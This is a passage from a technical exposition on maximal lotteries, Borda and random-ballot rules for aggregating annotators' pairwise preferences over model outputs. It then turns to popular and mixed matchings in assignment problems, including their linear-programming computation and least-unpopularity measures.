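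When a tie leaves more than one maximal lottery, software still has to return one. Rivest and Shen choose the one with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, which is the most even. In the tied row of the table, this gives A and C a probability of one half each. Missing data can also create ties, because Khalaf and colleagues set the margin to zero for any pair that nobody has compared. With many candidate outputs and few comparisons, many of the margins could be zero for this reason, and they would affect the lottery just as an even split among annotators would.

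### Counting only who won

Kreweras used a different version of the lottery, which ignores the size of each majority. The payoff is 1 for naming the majority winner, −1 for naming the loser and 0 for a tie. Fishburn's definition covers both versions, since it allows any payoff function f of the margin for which f(−t) = −f(t). The choice of function determines how much large majorities count relative to small ones. In the running example, it changes the probabilities considerably:

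| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Margin | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| Cube of the margin | 11% | 1% | 88% |

If there is a Condorcet winner, all three versions choose it with certainty. In a three-way cycle, the win-or-lose version always gives each output a probability of one third. In the example where 97 voters prefer a to b, b therefore gets one third, compared with 4% when the payoffs are margins.

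The win-or-lose version guarantees that, against any fixed rival, the drawn output is at least as likely to win the majority vote as to lose it. But it can still get less than half the votes on average, which only the version with margins as payoffs rules out. For example, if A, B and C each have probability one third, the expected margin against A is (0 − 0.4 + 0.1)/3 = −0.1, so 55% of the time an annotator would prefer a rival that always outputs A.

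The win-or-lose version needs only the majority's answer for each pair, not the vote counts. Halpern and colleagues report that many projects keep only that answer, so their developers can compute only this version. They would often get the same set of possible outputs as they would with the vote counts. In simulations by Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, the two lotteries almost always had the same support, largely because many of the electorates had a Condorcet winner. Only a handful of cases among millions had supports with no candidate in common.

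## What the lottery guarantees, and the case for other rules

With margins as payoffs, a maximal lottery has a combination of properties that no deterministic voting rule has. Most of these properties can be proved in a few lines. People disagree about whether they are the right ones to require, because requiring all of them excludes Borda and random ballot, which both have real merits.

### Which outputs the lottery can draw

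The guarantee that a Condorcet winner gets probability one extends to groups of outputs. The Smith set is the smallest set whose members each beat every output outside it. If three good replies form a cycle and each of them beats twenty poor ones, the three good replies are the Smith set, and the lottery never draws a poor one. If it sometimes did, a rival lottery could copy it but draw again whenever a poor reply came up. The rival would break even on average when the original drew a good reply and win when it drew a poor one, so the original would not be maximal.

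The lottery can also exclude members of the Smith set. In the example with 100 annotators, the extra output D belongs to the Smith set because it beats C, yet it gets probability zero. An output also gets probability zero if every annotator ranks the same other output above it.

### Duplicates, merged groups and dropped outputs

Exact duplicates do not change the result. If the sample contains several copies of one output, they share the probability that a single copy would get, and every other output keeps its own. Borda scores, by contrast, depend on the number of copies. The next table shows what happens in the running example when C appears more than once:

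| Copies of C | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Lottery: A | Lottery: B | Lottery: all copies of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 45.0% | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| 3 | 51.3% | 52.5% | 29% | 14% | 57% |

With three copies of C, the Borda winner changes from A to B, although nobody has changed their mind about anything.

A stronger property, composition-consistency, covers non-identical variants that every annotator ranks next to each other. The lottery treats such a group as one output, then divides the group's probability as it would if the variants were the only candidates. If C has two versions and 60% of annotators prefer the first, that version gets all of C's 4/7 probability. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee does not extend to near-clones, which can change the lottery however close they are to the original.

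Population-consistency means that if a developer collects votes in two countries and the same lottery is maximal in both, it is also maximal for the pooled votes. The lottery's expected margin against any output is zero or more in each country, and its pooled expected margin is a weighted average of those two, so it is also zero or more. The property does not cover countries whose maximal lotteries differ.

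Finally, a maximal lottery stays maximal when an output it never draws is removed. Borda lacks this property, as we saw when green affected the choice between red and blue.

### Two theorems that single out the lottery

Borda satisfies population-consistency, and several rules that always elect the Condorcet winner satisfy composition-consistency. Brandl and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule satisfies both, and that among rules that may randomize, only the maximal lottery does.

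The proof assumes that the rule depends only on what fraction of annotators hold each ranking, so the rule treats all annotators alike. With one annotator and two outputs, the rule must choose the output the annotator prefers. If two lotteries are acceptable, so is any mixture of them. If a lottery is acceptable right up to a tie, it must also be acceptable at the tie. The rule must also give a single lottery in nearly all cases and work for any number of outputs. With three or fewer outputs, cubing the margins gives another rule that meets both conditions.

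Together, population-consistency and composition-consistency imply majority rule when there are only two outputs, so an output preferred by 51% of voters is chosen with probability one. Anyone who thinks a 51–49 split should lead to a nearly even draw should reject composition-consistency. Random ballot, for instance, satisfies population-consistency and ignores exact duplicates, but it fails the stronger condition of composition-consistency.

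The other theorem starts from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility result of 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He required that the collective ranking respect unanimous preferences, and that its order of X and Y depend only on how people order X and Y, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The only rules that meet both conditions make one person a dictator.

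*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) keeps Arrow's two requirements but includes lotteries among the options and allows collective preferences to cycle. Instead of a ranking, it requires preferences over lotteries to be continuous, so that tiny changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference, and convex, so that if two lotteries are both better than a third, any mixture of them is too. It adds a technical symmetry condition and assumes that the rule treats people equally, that people may rank the outputs in any order, and that there are at least five outputs.

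Only one rule satisfies these assumptions. Under that rule, one lottery is preferred to another when a randomly chosen person is more likely to prefer the first lottery's draw to the second's than the reverse. The maximal lottery is the most preferred lottery under this rule.

### When one person's preferences over lotteries cycle

The theorem also restricts how each individual compares lotteries: a person must prefer whichever lottery is likelier to give the better draw. How much better the draw is cannot count. Consider someone who ranks four outputs a-b-c-d and has to choose among three lotteries:

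| Comparison | First gives the better draw | Second gives the better draw | Same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| c for certain, against 2/5 a and 3/5 d | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 2/5 a and 3/5 d, against 3/5 b and 2/5 d | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 3/5 b and 2/5 d, against c for certain | 60% | 40% | 0% |

In each row, this person prefers the first lottery. These preferences form a cycle, even though the person's ranking is consistent. This is called the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox.

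Brandl and Brandt accept the cycle. They argue that transitive preferences are needed only to guarantee a best option, and that continuity and convexity already guarantee one once mixtures are available. Here the rule for three-way cycles gives the best mixture, which assigns probability 1/11 to the lottery that gives c for certain and 5/11 to each of the other two lotteries. They also cite an experiment by Butler and Pogrebna (2018) that found significant evidence that people compare lotteries this way.

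The answer shows that a best option exists, but not that it is sensible. The mixture draws d, the worst output, with probability 5/11. If d gives dangerous medical advice and the other three outputs are adequate, most people would rather have c for certain than the mixture. Someone who cares only about getting a would choose the lottery with the highest chance of a. Both attitudes to risk are ordinary, but they are inconsistent with the theorem's conclusion about individuals.

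This assumption matters for the claim that people would themselves choose the maximal lottery over other rules. The lottery's basic guarantee does not depend on it, because that guarantee concerns how often annotators prefer the output the lottery draws, which only requires them to compare outputs. The characterisation by population- and composition-consistency does not use the assumption either.

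### How much average welfare a rule can lose

Rankings show which output people prefer but not how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average welfare this can cost. In their model, each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every output and prefers X to Y with probability

σ(η · (u(X) − u(Y))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, except that each user has their own utilities. The sharpness parameter η determines how reliably a user's choices follow those utilities. A user picks an output with utility 1 over one with utility 0 about 73% of the time if η is 1, and almost always if η is 10.

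A rule's distortion compares the highest average utility any output could give with the average utility the rule achieves. It is the largest ratio of the first to the second across all populations, assuming unlimited data. A distortion of 5 means that in some population, users get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

For the maximal lottery, the distortion is exactly

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

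which is 1.08 when η is 1, about 2.5 when η is 5, and almost exactly η/2 from there on. The proof uses the fact that the lottery's draw wins at least half the time against any fixed output, including the one with the highest average utility. For utilities between 0 and 1, the chance that a user prefers X to Y is at most

1/2 + η · (u(X)/4 − ℓ · u(Y)), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η.

Let X be the lottery's draw and Y the best output. Averaged over users and draws, the chance that a user prefers X to Y is at least 1/2, so the lottery's average utility is at least 4ℓ times the best possible. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the formula above.

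No rule can guarantee a better ratio if each user supplies only one comparison. Suppose η is 10 and 4.8% of users value output a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 95.2% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. When a is compared with another output, the small group almost always votes for a and the large group votes against it slightly more than half the time, so every contest ends 50–50. Output a has an average utility of about 0.048 and every other output about 0.0095, a fifth as much, but nothing in the votes distinguishes a from the rest.

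Reward training without a KL penalty chooses the Borda winner in the idealised case. When η is large, its distortion is at least about η, which is twice the lottery's, and at most about η²/4. Gölz and colleagues do not determine where in this range the distortion lies.

The lottery's bound still holds when there is a limit on how far the model may move from its reference model, provided the benchmark is under the same limit. Reward training can do much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in η. This can happen when most comparisons involve an output that the reference model almost never produces. The fit then scores the other outputs mainly by how they do against that one, so it may misrank the only outputs the model can realistically produce. It is an open question whether the distortion can be this large when the comparisons come from the reference model itself.

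A worst-case bound does not predict how a rule will do in an actual population, so the lottery's smaller bound does not mean that it gives higher average utility than Borda for most prompts. The bound is also on a ratio, which can be large even when the difference in utility is small. In the example, users get a fifth of the utility they could have had, but the loss is less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

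The bound on what other rules can achieve depends on each user revealing little. With two or more comparisons per user, a rule could use patterns in the same person's answers. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify how preferences are distributed in the population, and developers could then aim for average welfare directly.

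### The case for Borda

Borda favours broadly acceptable outputs, even when a majority prefers another output to them. Critics object that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2025) offers a more precise defence of Borda's rule. Suppose 45% of people rank three options x-z-y and 55% rank them y-x-z. A majority ranks y first, so y is the Condorcet winner and the lottery chooses it. Borda's rule chooses x. Maskin argues that the position of z is evidence of how strongly people feel about x and y. The 45% rank z between them, so their preference for x is probably stronger than the majority's preference for y.

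Maskin assumes that we have no reason to expect one option to differ from another before we know anything about them. The expected gap in utility between two options is then larger when a person ranks a third between them. For example, if each person's three utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, they average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 from best to worst. Across everyone, x then averages about 0.61 and y about 0.53, so Borda makes the better choice by picking x. If the 45% instead rank the options x-y-z, y averages about 0.64 and x still averages 0.61, and Borda switches to y.

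This switch violates Arrow's independence condition, because nobody has changed their order of x and y. Maskin therefore weakens the condition so that the collective order of x and y may also depend on how many options each person places between them. Borda is the only rule that satisfies this weaker condition together with some mild others, such as treating voters equally and options equally.

Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finitely many voters. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) uses fewer conditions. It shows that with four or more candidates and finitely many voters, the only rules that satisfy the weakened independence condition and equal treatment are Borda, its reverse, and a rule that declares everything tied.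 With three candidates, *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) finds rules that also qualify but are far from Borda.

Maskin responds to Arrow's theorem by weakening independence and keeping the collective ranking. Brandl and Brandt give up the ranking instead, which lets them keep independence. A developer who only needs a distribution to draw outputs from has little use for a complete ranking, so the ranking is easier to give up than independence.

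Maskin's inference about intensity is also fragile when a model generates the options. If z is a paraphrase of y, ranking z between x and y is almost no evidence of how strongly anyone prefers x to y. Maskin replies that people usually choose a voting rule before they know which options it will apply to, so the inference is right on average. It can still be wrong for a particular prompt, and whoever controls the sampling can exploit it, as in the example with three copies of C. Vote shares may also reflect intensity even without the Borda count. In the model of Gölz and colleagues, people who care a lot vote more consistently than people who hardly care, which affects the margins the lottery uses.

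### Random ballot and truthful answers

Random ballot picks one annotator at random and uses that person's favourite output. For the 100 annotators, it chooses A with probability 45%, B with 30% and C with 25%. Annotators have no reason to lie about their favourite, since their answer matters only if they are picked, and then they get the output they named. The rule also gives a minority's favourite a chance of being chosen in proportion to the minority's size.

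Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that random ballot is the only rule that treats people equally, never chooses an output that everyone likes less than another, and never rewards lying about preferences (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013, *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*). The maximal lottery has the first two properties, so it must sometimes reward lying.

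Random ballot is truthful, but it ignores all preferences below first place. If 100 people have 100 different favourites but the same second choice, it never draws that second choice, although 99 of the 100 prefer it to any given favourite. Even with only two outputs, preferred by 60% and 40% of annotators, random ballot gives a random annotator their preferred output only 52% of the time, compared with 60% under majority rule. It also randomizes whenever two annotators have different favourites, which will nearly always be the case for open-ended prompts.

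Gibbard's result assumes that nobody is indifferent between outputs, but annotators often find several equally good. The usual remedy is to draw a second annotator to break the first one's ties, then a third, and so on. Annotators still have no reason to misreport their preferences, but the resulting lottery can be worse for everyone than another available lottery. Aziz and colleagues give an example with four people and four outputs in which this method picks a and b with probability 5/12 each and c and d with probability 1/12 each. All four people would be better off with an even draw between a and b. A maximal lottery can never be improved on in this way.

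### How a false answer can move the lottery

Aziz and colleagues show how lying can pay under the maximal lottery with five annotators:

| Annotator | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a-c-b |
| 2 | a-b-c |
| 3 | b-c-a |
| 4 | b-c-a |
| 5 | c-a-b |

Here a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by three votes to two, so the lottery gives each output one third. If annotator 1 reports a-b-c instead, b's lead over c grows from one vote to three. This hurts c, the only output that beats a, so by the rule for three-way cycles, a's probability rises to 3/5 and those of b and c fall to 1/5 each. Annotator 1 gains from the lie however much they care about the difference between b and c.

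Aziz and colleagues prove that nobody can use a false answer to replace one certain output with another they prefer, which is possible under many common rules. Brandl and colleagues add that nobody can manipulate the lottery at all when there is a strict Condorcet winner. This second result holds if people prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give the better output, but not if they also weigh how much better that output is.

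Suppose annotator 3's true ranking is b-a-c. Then a beats both b and c by three votes to two and gets probability one. If annotator 3 reports b-c-a instead, this creates the cycle in the table, and each output gets probability one third. Annotator 3 is then as likely to get something worse than a as something better, so on the first view there is no gain. But if annotator 3 values b at 1, a at 0.1 and c at 0, the lie raises their expected utility from 0.1 to about 0.37.

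To gain from lying in either case, an annotator must know that majorities cycle or nearly cycle, and which contest to change. Someone who labels a few pairs and never sees anyone else's answers is unlikely to know this, but an organised group that can estimate the vote shares might.

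## Mixed popular matchings and how they are found

Matching theory studies how to assign people to positions, such as applicants to jobs or students to rooms. A mixed popular matching is a maximal lottery over these assignments, meaning a probability distribution that no other distribution beats in expected votes. Even a small problem has too many assignments to list, so the main difficulty is finding this distribution without comparing them all.

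### Voting on assignments

In the simplest version, each applicant ranks some or all of the jobs and prefers any job on their list to no job. Each job goes to at most one person, and the jobs have no preferences. To compare two assignments, every applicant votes for the one that gives them the better job and abstains if both give them the same one. An assignment, or matching, is popular if no other assignment beats it in this vote. Peter Gärdenfors introduced this idea in 1975 for markets in which both sides have preferences. *Popular Matchings*, by Abraham, Irving and colleagues (2007), gave the first fast method for finding a popular assignment, or showing that there is none, when only the applicants have preferences.

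Often there is none. Suppose Dev, Eva and Finn all rank three jobs in the same order, with Job 1 best and Job 3 worst, and consider these assignments:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assignment | Dev | Eva | Finn |
| Second assignment | Eva | Finn | Dev |
| Third assignment | Finn | Dev | Eva |

The second assignment beats the first by two votes to one, because Eva and Finn each move up a job while Dev drops from the best to the worst. For the same reason, the third beats the second and the first beats the third. The other three possible assignments form another cycle. Any assignment from one cycle ties with any from the other, because they differ only by a swap between two people, one of whom gains while the other loses. So none of the six is popular.

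A lottery that picks one of the three assignments in the table with equal probability solves the problem. Against any one of those three, the lottery wins by two votes to one a third of the time, loses by the same margin a third of the time, and otherwise picks the same assignment. It always ties with the other three possible assignments. No rival beats the lottery on average, so it is popular.

This cycle has the same margins as the one with Ana, Bob and Carla, but it arises for a different reason. Ana, Bob and Carla disagree about colours, whereas Dev, Eva and Finn all rank the jobs the same way. Annotators who all rank outputs alike never produce a cycle, because they can all have their favourite, but three or more applicants who all rank the jobs alike always do, because only one of them can have the best job. With 100 such applicants and 100 jobs, moving the person in the best job to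 the worst and everyone else up one job wins by 99 votes to 1.

### When a popular assignment exists

Abraham and colleagues show that, when the rankings contain no ties, an assignment is popular if and only if it fills every job that is someone's first choice and gives each applicant either their first choice or their fallback. An applicant's fallback is the highest-ranked job on their list that is nobody's first choice, or no job if the list has none.

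Such an assignment cannot lose to a rival, because each vote for the rival is offset by a different person's vote against it. Anyone who would do better under the rival must have their fallback in the original assignment, so any job they prefer is somebody's first choice. The original assignment gave that job to a person whose first choice it is, and the rival makes that person worse off.

If an assignment breaks these conditions, a short chain of moves produces one that defeats it. Suppose Gina has a job she likes less than her fallback, which Hal holds. If Gina gets her fallback, Hal gets his first choice, and whoever held that job gets none, two people gain and one loses. Dev, Eva and Finn all have Job 1 as their first choice and Job 2 as their fallback. Only two of them can get one of these jobs, so no popular assignment exists.

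Checking for a popular assignment this way takes time proportional to the total length of the applicants' lists, with no need to compare assignments in pairs. Abraham and colleagues used the method to measure how often one exists. They generated 1,000 problems of each kind, with equally many applicants and jobs and random rankings without ties:

| Jobs each applicant ranks | Popular assignment exists, 10 applicants | Popular assignment exists, 100 applicants |
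|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 20.4% |
| 10 | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| 100 | – | 0% |

Ties in the rankings make a popular assignment much more likely to exist. When 100 applicants ranked all 100 jobs and each job had an 80% chance of being tied with the one before it, 75.9% of problems had a popular assignment.

A popular assignment is also more likely to exist when there are spare jobs. In *Random Popular Matchings*, Mahdian (2006) considers applicants who rank all the jobs at random. He finds that as the numbers of applicants and jobs grow, the probability that a popular assignment exists approaches 1 if there are more than about 1.42 jobs per applicant, and 0 if there are fewer.

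The threshold is the point at which a giant connected group forms in a random network. The network's points are jobs, and each applicant is a line connecting their first choice to their fallback. A connected group can give all its applicants jobs only if it has at least as many jobs as applicants. Small groups nearly always do, but the giant group has too few jobs. With α jobs per applicant, a share e^(−1/α) of the jobs are nobody's first choice, and these are the possible fallbacks. On average, each job is the first choice of 1/α applicants, and each possible fallback has 1/(α · e^(−1/α)) applicants who would fall back on it. The giant group forms when the product of these averages exceeds 1, so the threshold is the solution of α² · e^(−1/α) = 1.

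Brandt, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Majoritarian Assignment Rules*, conclude from published simulations that cycles are even more frequent in assignment than in voting. This is true of large problems, but not of problems with three applicants and three jobs. With 100 applicants and 100 jobs, none of the 1,000 random problems had a popular assignment, whereas an election with 100 candidates and very many voters, all ranking at random, has a Condorcet winner about 9% of the time. With three applicants and three jobs, a popular assignment fails to exist only if all three rankings are identical, which happens in 1 in 36 random problems, or 2.8%. Three voters ranking three candidates at random have no Condorcet winner 5.6% of the time, which is twice as often.

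The comparison also treats a job as a candidate, although people vote on whole assignments. Ten applicants and ten jobs give about 3.6 million assignments, yet more than half of random problems this size have an assignment that loses to no other. If ten people ranked 3.6 million unrelated outputs at random, almost never would one output be unbeaten. Annotators choose one output for everyone instead of competing for the same jobs as applicants do, so rates from assignment problems are a poor guide to how often majority preferences over model outputs cycle.

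### From all assignments to a small table

Kavitha, Mestre and Nasre proved in *Popular mixed matchings* (2011) that every assignment problem has a popular mix. Their proof applies the minimax theorem to a game like the margin game for outputs, except that each player names an assignment. In principle, the earlier linear program can find the mix, with one probability per assignment and one constraint per rival assignment. But 20 applicants and 20 jobs give about 2.4 × 10^18 assignments, so the program is far too large to solve. Kavitha and colleagues make it small enough in three steps.

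They start by replacing the mix with a table. Let x(a, j) be the probability that the mix gives job j to applicant a. An applicant's vote depends only on their own job in each of the two assignments, and expected votes add up across applicants. To compare a mix x with a rival y, it is therefore enough to know

Σ x(a, i) · y(a, j) · v_a(i, j),

where the sum runs over all applicants a and all pairs of jobs i and j. Here v_a(i, j) is 1 if applicant a prefers i to j, −1 if they prefer j to i, and 0 if they are indifferent. It makes no difference who gets Job 2 when Dev gets Job 1, so long as everyone's individual chances stay the same.

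This table is called a fractional matching. Each applicant's probabilities add up to 1, counting "no job" as an option, and each job's add up to at most 1. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem shows that every table with these properties is an average of ordinary assignments. We can therefore search over tables instead of lotteries, then turn the best table back into a lottery over assignments. With 20 applicants and 20 jobs, the table has 400 entries.

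There are still too many possible rivals to check, so the second step finds the strongest one directly. For each applicant a and job j, define a weight

w(a, j) = the chance that the mix gives a something worse than j − the chance that it gives a something better.

This is the expected vote that the rival gains by giving j to a. The strongest rival is the assignment with the largest total weight, and standard algorithms find it quickly. The mix is popular exactly when this largest total is zero. For Dev, Eva and Finn, the equal mix gives every applicant each job with probability one third. Job 1 then has weight 2/3 for each of them, Job 2 has weight 0 and Job 3 has weight −2/3. Any rival that fills all three jobs has a total weight of zero, and leaving someone without a job lowers the total.

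It remains to find the table for which the strongest rival is as weak as possible. This is a minimum over tables of a maximum over rivals, which is not yet a linear program. The third step uses linear programming duality to replace the maximum with a minimum. Give each applicant a number α(a), which may be negative, and each job a number β(j), which may not, so that

α(a) + β(j) ≥ w(a, j) for every applicant a and job j.

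An assignment uses each applicant once and each job at most once. If we add up these inequalities over the pairs in the assignment, its total weight can be no larger than the sum of all the α's and β's. The duality theorem guarantees that the smallest such sum equals the weight of the strongest rival. Choosing the table, the α's and the β's together so as to minimise

Σ α(a) + Σ β(j)

is therefore a single linear program, because the weights w are themselves linear in the table. For 20 applicants and 20 jobs it has 440 unknowns.

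The α's and β's also give a short proof that a mix is popular, so we don't have to check each rival separately. In the three-person example, we can set α to −2/3 for each applicant and β to 4/3, 2/3 and 0 for the three jobs. Every inequality then holds and the numbers sum to zero, so no rival can beat the equal mix.

The same method works when some applicants' votes count for more, or when a job has several places. It also works for any zero-sum game in which the strategies are the corners of a shape described by a modest number of linear constraints, and the payoff is linear in each player's strategy. Assignments meet this condition because each applicant cares only about their own job. An annotator judges a whole response, so its parts don't receive separate votes that could be added up. The method therefore doesn't extend to the set of all possible responses to a prompt. It isn't needed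 for a short list of sampled responses, because the original linear program is already small.

### Why equal shares can lose

The example of Dev, Eva and Finn might suggest that we could skip the linear program and share each job equally among the people who want it most. Kavitha and colleagues show that this can fail, using a problem with five applicants and four jobs, P, Q, R and S. Applicants share their first choices equally and then share their second choices in the same way, as far as possible. Any remaining probability is the chance of having no job. The table compares this mix with one particular rival:

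| Applicant | Ranking | Chances under equal sharing | Job under the rival | Expected votes for the rival | Expected votes for equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uma | P-Q | P 1/3, Q 1/2, none 1/6 | P | 2/3 | 0 |
| Vic | P-Q | P 1/3, Q 1/2, none 1/6 | Q | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Wes | R-S | R 1/2, S 1/3, none 1/6 | R | 1/2 | 0 |
| Yan | R-S | R 1/2, S 1/3, none 1/6 | none | 0 | 5/6 |
| Zoe | P-S | P 1/3, S 1/3, none 1/3 | S | 1/3 | 1/3 |
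| Total | | | | 10/6 | 9/6 |

The rival wins by a sixth of a vote on average. One popular mix always assigns S to Zoe and decides the rest by a coin toss. On heads, Uma gets P, Vic gets Q, Wes gets R and Yan gets nothing. On tails, Uma and Vic swap jobs, and Yan gets R instead of Wes. Zoe never gets P, her first choice, but a rival that gives it to her can at best tie with this mix, because Uma or Vic would then have no job and their lost votes would cancel out what Zoe and the others gain.

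Popularity can also leave jobs empty. Kavitha and colleagues describe a problem in which ten applicants share a first choice and each has a different second choice. Each of those second choices is the first choice of a different one of ten other applicants, whose own second choices nobody else wants. All 20 people could have a job if everyone took their second choice. But every popular mix gives the second group their first choices, which leaves only the one shared job for the first group, so only 11 of the 20 people have a job.

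As the groups get larger, the share of people in work falls towards one half, but it can never fall below half of the maximum possible. The proof compares a popular mix with an assignment that gives jobs to the most people. When an assignment is drawn from the mix, everyone who has a job only in the largest assignment votes for the largest assignment, and only people with a job in the drawn one can vote for the drawn one. Since the mix doesn't lose on average, the expected number of people it gives jobs to is at least the expected shortfall from the maximum, and so at least half the maximum. As with the distortion of the maximal lottery, a mix that does well in votes can still do much worse by another measure, in this case the number of people with jobs.

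Assignment problems usually have more than one popular mix. Brandt, Hofbauer and Suderland (2017), in *Majority Graphs of Assignment Problems and Properties of Popular Random Assignments*, sampled problems with random rankings and equal numbers of applicants and jobs. Exactly one table of probabilities was popular in 25% of problems with three applicants, 4.4% with five and 0.9% with seven. Maximal lotteries over outputs are usually unique because exact ties are rare. Ties are common in assignment because many applicants abstain, and because a swap between two applicants with the same preferences always gets one vote for and one against.

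If all applicants rank the jobs alike, the equal mix is the only popular mix when the number of applicants is odd, but there are infinitely many when it is even. With four applicants, for example, one popular mix gives two of them Job 1 or Job 3, each with probability one half, and the other two Job 2 or Job 4, also with probability one half each. The first two are better off, although all four have the same preferences. A popular mix therefore need not be fair to individuals, and an organiser who wants fairness must require it separately.

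### When the jobs have preferences too

In many markets, employers also rank applicants, and both sides vote. If nobody's ranking contains ties, a popular matching always exists, so no lottery is needed. This is because every stable matching is then popular. A matching is stable if no applicant and employer both prefer each other to their current partners. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1962 how to find a stable matching in any such market.

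A stable matching is popular because no rival matching can win a vote against it. Two people newly paired by the rival cannot both be better off, because they would then have preferred each other to their partners in the stable matching, which stability rules out. At least one of them votes against the rival, so their two votes add up to zero or less. Pairs that stay together abstain, and anyone who loses a partner without gaining another votes against the rival.

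Lotteries are still useful in these markets if an organiser also cares about which pairs form. Huang and Kavitha (2021), in *Popularity, Mixed Matchings, and Self-Duality*, give each possible pair a utility and look for the popular mix with the highest average total utility. One of their examples has three applicants, here called Kim, Lee and Mo, and two employers, North and South. All three applicants prefer North, and both employers rank Kim first, Lee second and Mo third.

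The only popular matching is the stable one, which pairs Kim with North and Lee with South. Suppose the organiser would rather pair Lee with North and Kim with South, and values each of those two pairs at 10 and every other pair at zero. This swapped matching is not popular, because it loses by three votes to two to a rival that pairs Kim with North and Mo with South. But the same rival loses to the stable matching by two votes to one. If the organiser tosses a coin between the stable matching and the swapped one, the rival ties on average, and no other rival wins on average. The coin toss is therefore popular, and its average value is 10, compared with zero for the stable matching. If the swapped matching had a probability of more than one half, the rival would win.

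Huang and Kavitha prove that in any market with strict rankings on both sides, some popular mix with the highest possible average utility consists of two matchings, each with probability one half. The popular tables of probabilities form a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and average utility is linear in the table, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. At every corner, each probability is 0, 1/2 or 1, so each person has at most two possible partners. If we link every person to these partners, the links form paths and closed loops, and taking alternate links separates them into two matchings.

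The hard part is showing that the corners have this form. Huang and Kavitha begin with markets in which a stable matching leaves nobody without a partner. For any popular mix, they line up each person's possible partners in order of preference along a strip, giving each partner a length equal to their probability. They cut each strip at a point determined by the solution of a linear program and swap the two pieces. The partners at the same position on all the strips form a matching, and every matching found this way is popular. The mix is an average of these matchings, and the best of them is worth at least as much as the mix, so no coin toss is needed in these markets. Probabilities of one half appear only when a stable matching leaves some people without a partner, and they derive that case from the first.

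Allowing a lottery also makes the best solution easier to find. Finding the single popular matching with the highest utility is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases, but a linear program finds the best popular mix quickly. Kavitha (2019) notes in *Popular Matchings: Good, Bad, and Mixed* that when any two people can be partners, as with roommates, even deciding whether a popular matching exists is NP-hard, while a popular mix always exists and is easy to compute.

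The one-coin result depends on strict rankings. If North and South are indifferent between Kim, Lee and Mo, only the applicants' votes matter, and all three rank North first, South second and no job last. This is the same cycle as with Dev, Eva and Finn, with "no job" in place of Job 3. Huang and Kavitha point out that no half-and-half mix is popular here, but a mix of three matchings, each with probability one third, is popular. A single coin toss is also not enough for choosing an output when there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, because a maximal lottery then mixes at least three outputs.

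### Matching as a special case of voting

An assignment problem becomes an election if we treat each assignment as a candidate and each applicant as a voter who is indifferent between assignments that give them the same job. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* uses this translation to match the main concepts of the two fields:

| Matching theory | Voting |
|---|---|
| Popular assignment | Weak Condorcet winner |
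| Mixed popular assignment | Maximal lottery |
| Least-unpopular assignment, by margin | Winner under the minimax rule |

Assignment is a special case of voting, so whatever holds for all elections holds for assignments, but the reverse is not true. We learn nothing new about outputs from the existence of a popular mix, because a maximal lottery exists for any set of margins. Results that rely on the structure of assignments, such as the small linear program and the single coin toss, need a separate argument to apply to outputs.

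Some of these special results are clearly false for outputs. One concerns the Smith set, which contains every option a maximal lottery can draw. With at least five applicants, the same number of jobs, and strict rankings, this set contains one assignment, two, all but two, all but one, or all of them. In most problems it excludes at most two assignments, and it can include assignments that give many people their last choice. For outputs, the Smith set can be any size, so it can exclude many poor replies.

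Another result holds for assignments but not for model outputs: every Pareto-optimal assignment beats or ties with at least half of all assignments. An assignment or output is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. If one annotator ranks an output first and the other 99 rank it last, the output is Pareto-optimal because any change would be worse for the first annotator, yet it loses to every other output by 99 votes to 1.

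## Least-unpopular choices: picking one output without a draw

A department that assigns teaching assistants to classes may have to publish one assignment, and a developer may want the same answer to a prompt every time. When every option loses to some other, one natural choice is the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Matching theorists call this option least-unpopular, and voting theorists call the rule that picks it minimax. Such an option is easy to find in a short list of outputs but hard to find among assignments. In both settings, choosing it gives up the lottery's guarantee that no rival wins on average.

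### Unpopularity margin and factor

McCutchen's *The least-unpopularity-factor and least-unpopularity-margin criteria* proposes two measures of an assignment's unpopularity. If a rival assignment makes u people better off and v people worse off, it wins by a margin of u − v and a factor of u/v. An assignment's unpopularity margin is the largest margin by which any rival beats it, and its unpopularity factor is the largest such factor. A popular assignment has a margin of zero and a factor of at most 1. If some people could gain without anyone losing, the factor is infinite.

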